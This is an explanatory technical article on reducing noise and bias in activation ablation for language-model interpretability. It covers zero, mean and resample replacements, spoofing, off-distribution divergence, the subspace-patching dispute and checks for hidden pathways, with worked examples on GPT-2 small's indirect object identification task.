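# Reducing noise in activation ablation for language-model interpretability

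## What is an ablation, and what makes its result noisy?

Ablation helps show what one part of a neural network does. A researcher runs a trained network, replaces the output of one part with another value, and measures how much the network's answer changes. If the answer gets much worse, it presumably depended on that part. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained models compute internally, use ablation first to find the parts that matter for a task and later to check their explanation of how those parts work together.

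Ablation results are often hard to trust. Overwriting an activation can disrupt other parts of the network, the effect varies from one input to the next, and two seemingly reasonable versions of the same experiment can identify different parts as important.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. At any depth, the running total is the original vector plus everything added by earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

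A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is a block of simple units called neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens by taking it from the stream at one position and adding it to the stream at another. The MLP works at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

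An activation is any intermediate value the model computes, such as the output of one head at one position. A head's output is added to the residual stream as one term of a sum, so it is easy to remove. But every later layer takes its input from that sum, so removing one term changes the input to all of them, which causes many of the difficulties with ablation.

### A small task in a small model

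Much of the evidence about ablation comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The answer is a single token, the obvious wrong answer is "John", and a researcher can make thousands of prompts by swapping names, places and objects in a template.

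Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Roughly, Duplicate Token Heads detect that John appears twice, S-Inhibition Heads reduce the attention that later heads give to the repeated name, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. There are several other groups, including heads that make the right answer less likely.

GPT-2 small is very small by 2026 standards, and findings about it may not carry over to a frontier model. Researchers still use it, partly because they can compare their results with many earlier ones. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), for example, tested it alongside two much larger Qwen models in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

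### An ablation, step by step

Suppose the question is what one of the Name Mover Heads contributes.

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and record the logits.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but when the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite the head's output with a replacement value (zero, say, or an average, or the head's output on another prompt).
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
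4. Compare the new logits with the old ones.
5. Repeat for many prompts and average.

The same method works on larger or smaller parts of a model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large parts, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and moving on to heads, neurons and single connections once it is clear roughly where to look.

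Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect of ablating a component A in a model M as the ablated model's performance minus the full model's:

Δ = P(M with A ablated) − P(M)

Here P is the performance measure the researcher has chosen. On IOI, this is usually the logit difference, the score for Mary minus the score for John. If the full model averages 3.56 and ablating a head lowers that to 3.06, the effect is −0.50. The sign convention varies between papers. Li and Janson measure a loss, where higher is worse, so damage gives a positive effect, and some papers subtract in the opposite order.

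Where the overwriting happens also matters. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix, which mixes them, before adding anything to the stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports an audit of existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. The faulty version ran without crashing and produced a plausible ranking. On a simple word-copying task, however, its effects had a correlation of 0.057 with those from the correct version, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

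Even a correctly measured −0.50 describes the head's effect only while the rest of the network is in its normal state. Kadu and colleagues point out that researchers often reuse such numbers as if they would still hold after some earlier head had changed, and that experiments on one component at a time generally can't test this assumption. To test it, they altered an S-Inhibition Head, then measured the output twice, once with the Name Mover's normal output held in place and once with a replacement. The Name Mover's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This supports the assumption for one connection in one circuit, and they treat the result as exploratory.

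### Measuring the change in the output

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so an average of 3.56 corresponds to Mary being about 35 times as likely as John. It does not measure how likely any other word in the vocabulary is.

KL divergence compares the full and ablated models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary. It is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)), where P(t) is the full model's probability for t and Q(t) is the ablated model's. It equals zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. It doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is right, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

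An ablation can leave the logit difference unchanged and still produce a nonzero KL divergence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 48%, John 2% and all other words together 50%. After an ablation, Mary has 24%, John 1% and the others 75%, with the probability of each other word up by half. Mary is still 24 times as likely as John, so the logit difference is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.14. The component affects how likely the model is to produce either name, but not its preference between them.

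Accuracy, the share of prompts that the model gets right, is the easiest measure to explain and the coarsest. It depends heavily on what counts as right. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the other name on 99.3% of IOI prompts. When Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the same model for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, they took its top-scoring token from the whole vocabulary as its answer and got 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The prompts also differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the scoring rule.

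Accuracy is also insensitive to damage near 0% and 100%. Huang measured GPT-2 small at 0.0% on simple additions, so no ablation could lower the score. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, and removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top choice on any prompt. The log-probability of the right answer still changed in both cases. A graded measure such as log-probability or logit difference seems the better default for most ablation work.

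### Circuits and faithfulness

Ablating components one by one identifies those that may contribute to a task. To test whether a group of them performs the task together, researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the connections that carry one node's output to another's input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that ablating a node changes what every later component receives, while ablating an edge changes what one chosen component receives. For instance, one could ablate the edge from an S-Inhibition Head to a single Name Mover and keep the head's other connections intact.

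A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that supposedly carries out a given task. Everything else in the model is the circuit's complement. The standard test is to ablate the whole complement at once and check whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues left the 26 heads of the IOI circuit running only at the token positions where they matter, about 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, and they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

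That percentage takes zero as its starting point, though a model with everything ablated may not score zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore define faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the average score with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(M) is the full model's score, and m(∅) is the score of the empty circuit, with every component ablated. Take 3.10 for the circuit and 3.56 for the model, as in IOI, and suppose that the empty circuit scored 1.0. Faithfulness is then 2.10/2.56, or 0.82. With an empty circuit at zero it would be 0.87 again.

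A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on the chosen measure, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with everything ablated. One can score the complement with the same formula by ablating the circuit instead. If the circuit contains all the relevant components, the complement should score near 0. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. For example, a circuit that leaves out the heads that push against the right answer can score above 1, even though leaving them out makes it a worse description of the model.

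### Features

Heads and neurons are awkward units of analysis because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation in more convenient units. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, nearly all of them zero on any given token. Its decoder multiplies each strength fᵢ by a fixed direction vᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector b, so that x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b. The training loss penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The directions together form the SAE's dictionary. A feature is one entry in the dictionary, with its direction and its strength on a given token; some papers, including *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), call it a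 latent. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as the activation had dimensions, and crowdworkers rated the features as clearly easier to interpret than neurons. To ablate a feature, researchers change its strength and rebuild the activation. They must also decide what to do with the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Three problems under one name

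Wang and colleagues decided against replacing activations with zero because it gave "noisy results in practice". They suspected this happened because later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, which replacement with zero removes along with the information. That would be a side effect of the replacement, not random scatter. "Noise" in an ablation can also mean ordinary variation between inputs or dependence on an arbitrary choice of procedure, and each of the three needs a different remedy.

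A simple sum separates the side effects from the variation. Write the effect of an ablation on prompt number i as

Δᵢ = w + b + eᵢ

where w is the average loss from the component's own missing work, b is the average side effect of the replacement, and eᵢ is the amount by which this prompt departs from the average. Only w is what the researcher wants to know. Averaging over n independent prompts shrinks the contribution of the eᵢ roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and does nothing at all to b.

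An ablation's effect can vary widely between inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effects of single edges in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. At that ratio, the standard error is about 16% of the mean with ten prompts and 5% with a hundred. The remedy is to use more inputs and report an interval for the mean. The spread across prompts should be reported too, because if a component matters a great deal on half the prompts and not at all on the rest, the average doesn't describe its effect on either half.

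Side effects bias an ablation's result, so more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, where the replacement value inserts false or inconsistent information that later layers then use. Spoofing is part of the bias term b. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions push internal states off-distribution, into states the model doesn't produce when it runs normally, although some of these shifts are harmless.

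Huang's corrected experiment shows that a statistically clean result can still contain such a bias. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on two separate halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. Zeroing one of the top five heads lowered the model's log-probability by 0.41 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.47, compared with 0.03 for heads picked at random. But these results all came from zero ablation, and Huang concedes that part of the effect could reflect the abnormal value rather than the loss of what the heads compute. Another thousand prompts would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how large that part is. Measuring it requires changing the replacement or the intervention itself.

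An ablation's result also depends on the procedure. Miller and colleagues count six choices in any circuit test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, which value to insert, at which token positions, whether to destroy the normal signal or restore it in a corrupted run, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement. They compared seven well-known studies and found no two that had made all six choices alike. Each combination is defensible, and results may repeat closely within any one of them, so the dependence only shows when someone changes a choice and reruns the test.

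That is possible only if the paper states its settings, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output measure and the reference data among the choices that often go unstated. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows a better practice. It uses zero ablation in its main experiments, then repeats them with mean ablation to check whether the conclusions hold. If they don't, the two results may both be correct. In the IOI task, zeroing a head also removes the information that a name should come next, while replacing its output with an average over prompts with other names keeps that information, so the two experiments test slightly different things.

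## Why does removing a component disturb more than that component's own work?

When a researcher ablates a component, the later layers receive a replacement value and process it exactly as they would a real output. An ablation can therefore do damage through spoofing as well as through deletion, the loss of information that the researcher wants to measure. Li and Janson describe two forms of spoofing. The replacement may carry information that fits some other input, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were that input. Or it may conflict with information from the intact components, giving the later layers a combination that never occurred in training, which can make their outputs incoherent.

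Both forms can occur in the IOI task. The S-Inhibition Heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the Name Movers then attend to the other name. In the example with Mary and John, the repeated name came second. If a researcher replaces the outputs of all the S-Inhibition Heads with their values from a prompt where the repeated name came first, the Name Movers attend less to Mary, the first name, and more to John. This pushes the model towards the wrong name, whereas removing the signal would only have weakened its preference between the two. If the researcher replaces the output of only one of these heads, the Name Movers receive signals for both positions at once, which is the second form.

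Li and Janson estimated a lower limit on the damage caused by spoofing. Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value that doesn't depend on the current input, so all three delete everything the component conveyed about that input. If one such value does less damage than another, the difference must be spoofing. They therefore trained a constant to do as little damage as possible (optimal ablation) and used it as the baseline. For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for that component, spoofing caused at least two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The true shares may be higher, since even the best constant can mislead the later layers a little.

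### Normal values in an abnormal combination

Using only values that the model really produces can still create conflicts, as Grant and colleagues show with a geometric example. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and its natural values fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural activations on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% more than the radius. The model therefore never produces this combination, even though it often produces each coordinate separately.

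The same problem arises with shapes other than discs. Every such mixture is natural only if the set of natural activations contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. We can build any such combination by starting with an activation that has the desired first coordinate, copying in the desired second coordinate from another activation, and continuing through the remaining coordinates. If each step stays inside the natural set, so does the final combination. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property, so with any other convex shape, some patches must land outside.

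The same argument applies if each "coordinate" is the whole output of one head. All the heads respond to the same text, so their outputs are correlated and don't occur in every combination. Replacing one head's output with its value from another prompt can therefore create a state that no prompt would produce. Replacing it with an average can do the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the mean of points on a circle lies at the centre, which isn't on the circle. If the points filled the whole disc, the centre would be an ordinary point, so whether mean ablation goes off-distribution depends on the shape of the natural set, which researchers rarely know.

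Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods shift real activations:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations. They applied it to 100 contexts, at four token positions, in each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- For SAEs, they replaced 2,000 activations in layer 25 of the same model with the SAE's reconstructions.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the directions in an activation that carry a chosen variable, and then swaps the values along those directions between two inputs. They took 1,000 altered activations from an existing experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model.

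Grant and colleagues mainly used Earth Mover's Distance, the average distance that the points of one cloud must travel to form the other when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The SAE result is the most relevant to ablation because no feature had been removed. Rewriting the activation was enough to shift it. But a shift doesn't by itself invalidate a conclusion, and Grant and colleagues don't claim that it does.

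### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some shifts have no effect. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, a shift v in the null space of W doesn't change the layer's output, because Wv = 0 and so W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless when it lies in directions like these, which don't affect later computation. They call it pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output when active.

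Whether a shift in the null space is harmless depends on the claim being made. The shift doesn't affect a claim about what the layer outputs, but it could undermine a claim about what one particular weight contributes.

A small network illustrates the pernicious case. It adds the outputs of three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural inputs. An experimenter takes the class-B activations and adds the average difference between the classes, expecting the network to switch to A.

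| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched inputs switch to class A, as predicted, but the first input's entire total comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A natural class-A input also gets a total of 0.5, so the problem can't be detected from the output. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations, unit 3 became inactive and the input no longer switched to class A.

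A researcher can therefore mistake a misleading result for confirmation, because the predicted change in behaviour occurred, but through a route the model doesn't normally use. Ordinary ablation has a similar weakness. Someone who suspects that a head is important expects its removal to hurt performance, but an off-distribution replacement can hurt performance even if the head doesn't matter.

A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the network outputs a third class only when a separate context signal is strong enough. At a strength between 0.75 and 1, the signal never produces that class on natural inputs, but it does after the patch because unit 3 adds to the signal. An experimenter who tested only weaker signals would see the expected class A every time. Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in varied contexts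 but concede that nobody can test them all.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already argued about a version of this problem in real language models. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied patches that change an activation only along one direction. They warned that such a patch can succeed by combining two directions, neither of which produces the behavior in a normal run. The activation differs between the two inputs along the first direction, but this difference has no effect on later layers. Changing the activation along the second direction would affect the output, but it normally stays constant there. A patch along the sum of the two directions uses the variation in the first to move the activation along the second.

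Their minimal example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Normally, only the third unit contributes to the output. Suppose the network runs on x = 1, and the value from x = 5 is patched in along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the number, even though it didn't change the third unit.

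To look for this in GPT-2 small, they used DAS to find a direction for the position of the names in IOI. They searched in the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers and which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The problem is likely to occur in an MLP because many directions in its activation space have no effect on anything later. This MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix compresses their values into the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space have no such effect. For comparison, they trained a second direction in the residual stream. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value, so a fall of 100% would remove the model's preference for the right name.

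| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and the residual-stream direction was genuine. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on the part of it that has no effect through later weights, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect when the corresponding part was removed, although that part was approximated from what three Name Movers read.

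Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in many directions, including ones that later weights ignore, and the researchers saw no reason why a genuine representation should avoid those. They also applied the test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is genuine. Removing the ignored part of that unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would wrongly reject a genuine direction.

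This counterexample seems to me weaker than it looks, and the reason is a matter of arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues left the remaining direction at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1 before patching. With rescaling, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the genuine direction passes, but so does the illusory one. In a network with a single output, only one direction affects the output, and both candidates reduce to it, so this toy network can't show whether the test works.

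The evidence from GPT-2 is more informative. Wu and colleagues noted that the MLP patch made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, far below its accuracy on the task, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the work in IOI, so if one component changes the logit difference by almost half, that effect is substantial even if the answer rarely changes. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so this result is evidence against treating such directions as discoveries about the model.

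Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general explanation. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the IOI example, the learned direction scored 46.7% and the whole MLP −8%, so the rest would have to contribute about −55 points.

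Training tends to select such directions when it rewards ever larger effects. In one sentiment task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction trained in the usual way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Patching the whole activation requires no training, so researchers can report it beside any learned direction with little extra compute.

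### Checking and limiting the divergence

A quick check is to make an equally large disturbance somewhere it shouldn't matter. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used this control in studying how Gemma 3 arrives at the confidence it states in words. Interventions at the token position of interest and at the next position pushed activations off-distribution by similar amounts, but their effects on stated confidence differed markedly. General disruption therefore can't explain the result, although a hidden pathway specific to the position of interest still could.

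Another approach is to measure how unusual each patched activation is. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for reward models (which score a language model's answers during training), uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of that component's activations in normal runs. Because of the covariance, a shift of a given size counts for more in directions where activations normally vary little. The library flags any activation with D above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference in reward, and pernicious otherwise.

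Nadaf tested the library on two 8-billion-parameter reward models but reports no test of these labels against cases with a known answer. Patching all 64 attention and MLP blocks for one pair of answers took about 30 minutes on an A100 GPU, and the check also needs a set of normal runs to estimate μ and Σ. The default threshold of 2 also looks doubtful. These models' activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a typical point in a normal distribution with that many dimensions has a distance of about √4096 = 64, so that cutoff would flag almost everything unless one rescales the distance. More seriously, the second step can label a sound result pernicious, because patching a component that really matters should also have a large effect.

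Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance checks against known answers. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts and respond only when an intervention pushes the internal state outside its usual range. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

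They scored each check by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success that used the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a genuine one; guessing gives 0.5. The distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about choosing "he" or "she", and no higher than 0.62 on any task. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

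Distance fails because it measures only how far an activation has moved, while the effect depends on what later layers do with the change. A long move within the null space changes nothing, but a short move outside it can switch on a hidden unit. In a small synthetic network, distance thresholds strict enough to catch 90% of the pernicious cases also flagged 93–100% of the harmless null-space ones. The scores below 0.5 suggest the interventions using planted pathways often stayed closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did. Liu and Chen think this is because a small push can trigger a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

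Grant and colleagues propose a check that does measure the effect. It isolates the off-distribution part of a patched activation, adds it to a set of natural activations, and tests whether the output changes. In the synthetic network it wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless cases, but in the language models its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

Liu and Chen had more success by looking further downstream. Their test reruns the patched model, clamps each later MLP neuron to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The score was 0.82–1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. The test requires an extra run for each intervention and covers only MLP neurons at the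 final position. Other components may also compensate for the clamping.

In unmodified models, this test attributed at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions to out-of-range activity, so this more visible kind of pathway seems to explain few of them. But the test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of activations was abnormal, so it provides almost no evidence about how common those cases are.

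Researchers can also try to prevent the divergence while training an intervention. Grant and colleagues do this by adding a counterfactual latent loss to DAS. If a swap should produce an activation that encodes "plural" and "past tense", they average natural activations that encode both, and penalise the patched activation for differing from this average in position or direction. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the success rate of the swaps. In a synthetic task, training with a version of this loss alone gave an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and success was above 99% for both. The directions found with this loss also transferred better to new classes.

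The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values. The dataset for the 7-billion-parameter experiment contained few such examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate one for every intervention. The loss also penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence, and a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen instead penalized abnormal activity in later layers, using GPT-2 small with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were detectable in individual neurons, the penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on them from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. However, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from planted pathways. Both penalties need an intervention with trainable parameters,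 so neither can be applied to zero or mean ablation, where only the replacement value can be changed.

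## What should replace the activation: zero, an average or a value from another input?

The usual replacement values in an ablation are zero, an average over a dataset, the component's value on another input, or its normal value with random noise added. These differ in how much false information they pass to later layers and in which information they remove, so researchers who choose different values may be asking different questions about the same component.

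In an invented example, a component outputs a number a, which is 3 on half of the prompts and 7 on the rest. The later layers compute |a − 4|, so the normal result is 1 or 3. The table gives the mean squared error of each ablation, the squared difference between the ablated and normal results averaged over prompts. Here x is the current input, and D is a reference dataset that the researcher chooses.

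| Ablation | Value used in place of a(x) | What the later layers still receive | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing from the component | 5 |
| Mean | The average of a(x′) over all x′ in D | Whatever is the same throughout D | 2 |
| Resample | a(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D | Whatever is the same throughout D, plus the details of x′ | 2 |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is the matched input | Whatever x and π(x) share, plus the changed detail | 4 |
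| Gaussian noise | a(x) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ | A blurred copy of the normal value | About 2.9 if σ = 2 |

The counterfactual row assumes that a is 3 when the repeated name in an IOI prompt comes first and 7 when it comes second, and that the matched prompt swaps the two positions. Li and Janson call zero, mean and resample ablation "total" because the replacement doesn't depend on x, and the other two "partial" because their replacements can still carry information about x.

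### Zero ablation

Zero ablation shows what the model does when the component contributes nothing. In the example, the later layers compute |0 − 4| = 4 on every prompt. That is 3 too high when the normal result is 1, and 1 too high when it is 3, so the mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The method needs no reference data and only one ablated run per prompt.

The drawback of zero ablation is that it also removes any constant offset that later components rely on, as Wang and colleagues suspected in IOI. If the component output 7 on every prompt, its output would carry no information about which prompt the model was processing. Its average and its value on any other prompt would also be 7, so mean and resample ablation would leave the result at 3, but zero ablation would change it to 4. The forum post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* also warns that in circuit evaluation, zeroing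 a part with a constant, nonzero output is likely to produce a very bad faithfulness score, while resampling it produces a very good one.

Whether this is an error depends on the research question. Zero ablation is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know how a model produces a behaviour from scratch, because they have to account for the constant part too.

Zero is usually off-distribution as well. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), this is typical of networks trained without some form of layer dropout, which switches off random layers during training. Li and Janson note that a network trained with dropout learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing, so zero ablation in that network measures the loss of information accurately. This doesn't help much with an existing model, because retraining it with dropout changes the model under study. Dropout also encourages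 a network to spread the same work over many components, which makes each one's contribution harder to find.

In some networks, though, zero does less damage than the mean. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared the two in 11-layer networks trained to classify small photographs. They ablated more and more feature maps. A feature map is the grid of outputs that one filter produces across an image. Zeroing the maps did significantly less damage than setting each point of the grid to its average.

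A likely reason is that these networks use the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero. A filter therefore normally outputs zero when its feature is absent, while replacing its output with the average amounts to a faint detection in every image. Morcos and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they pointed out that replacing a unit's activation with a value far from its usual range should do a lot of harm.

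### What an average removes depends on the dataset

Mean ablation measures what the model loses when a component stops distinguishing between the inputs in D. In the example, the average is 5 and the result is |5 − 4| = 1 on every prompt. This is correct for half of the prompts and 2 too low for the others, so the mean squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

Miller and colleagues explain that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference dataset and keep what stays constant. For example, all IOI prompts share the information that a name should come next, so these methods keep it.

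Miller and colleagues advised using zero ablation to study a circuit that includes this information, and mean ablation to study a circuit when the information is treated as given. A commenter on their forum post objected that a mean over ordinary web text should work just as well as zero for studying the first kind of circuit, because most web text doesn't call for a name. Miller agreed that the advice was imprecise.

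The numerical example supports the commenter's point. Suppose the component outputs 0 on ordinary text, and task prompts make up 1% of a large corpus. The corpus average is then 0.05 and the error is 4.8, almost the same as for zero ablation. The error was 2 when the average came from task prompts alone. If a paper reports "mean ablation" without specifying the dataset, readers can't tell which of these two averages replaced the activation.

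An average activation also depends on the mix of cases in the dataset. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B to check its own answers to trivia questions, and it accepted 98% of the correct answers and 68% of the incorrect ones. An average over randomly chosen trials would therefore have come mostly from trials where the model accepted its answer, and inserting it could have pushed the model towards accepting.

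To prevent this, they averaged over 200 separate trials, 50 from each combination of a correct or incorrect answer and acceptance or rejection. They computed a separate average for each token position under study. This keeps whatever the component always outputs at that position, which an average over all positions would mix with its outputs elsewhere.

A small reference set causes a different problem, because its average is noisy. With four randomly chosen reference prompts in the example, the average can be 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The error is 2 half of the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 5 a quarter of the time. Testing more prompts with the same average wouldn't fix this. Miller and colleagues suspect that averages over only a few IOI prompts likewise push the model towards particular wrong answers, while averages over many prompts only remove information. A larger reference set takes little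 compute, because one run per reference prompt is enough to calculate the averages for every component.

### An average is not always a natural value

The average activation is often not a value the model normally encounters, although researchers sometimes justify mean ablation by saying that it is, unlike zero. The component in the example never outputs 5. When activations form two clusters, their average may lie in the gap between them.

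If the later layers in the example compute |a − 5| instead, both 3 and 7 give 2, so the information in the component makes no difference to the result. Resample ablation correctly gives an error of 0. Mean ablation inserts 5, which gives a result of 0 and an error of 4, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the component's information was important.

Kumaran and colleagues warn against treating the average activation as a neutral state. Averaging activations for correct and incorrect answers doesn't produce an encoding of medium confidence, just as averaging word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't produce "mediocre". They make the more modest and defensible claim that mean ablation is a way to disrupt a token position's contribution.

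Peak ablation is meant to avoid the gap by using the component's most common value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed it in 2024, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, after finding that some neurons' activations had two peaks, neither at zero. A neuron here is one of the numbers that make up a head's output before the final mixing matrix. To find the peak, the researchers sorted each neuron's activations into narrow bins and took the midpoint of the fullest bin. In the numerical example, 3 and 7 are equally common, and either gives an error of 2.

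They then ablated random halves of all the attention neurons in several models and measured how often the top prediction was right:

| Model | No ablation | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 26.0–29.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9–27.0% |

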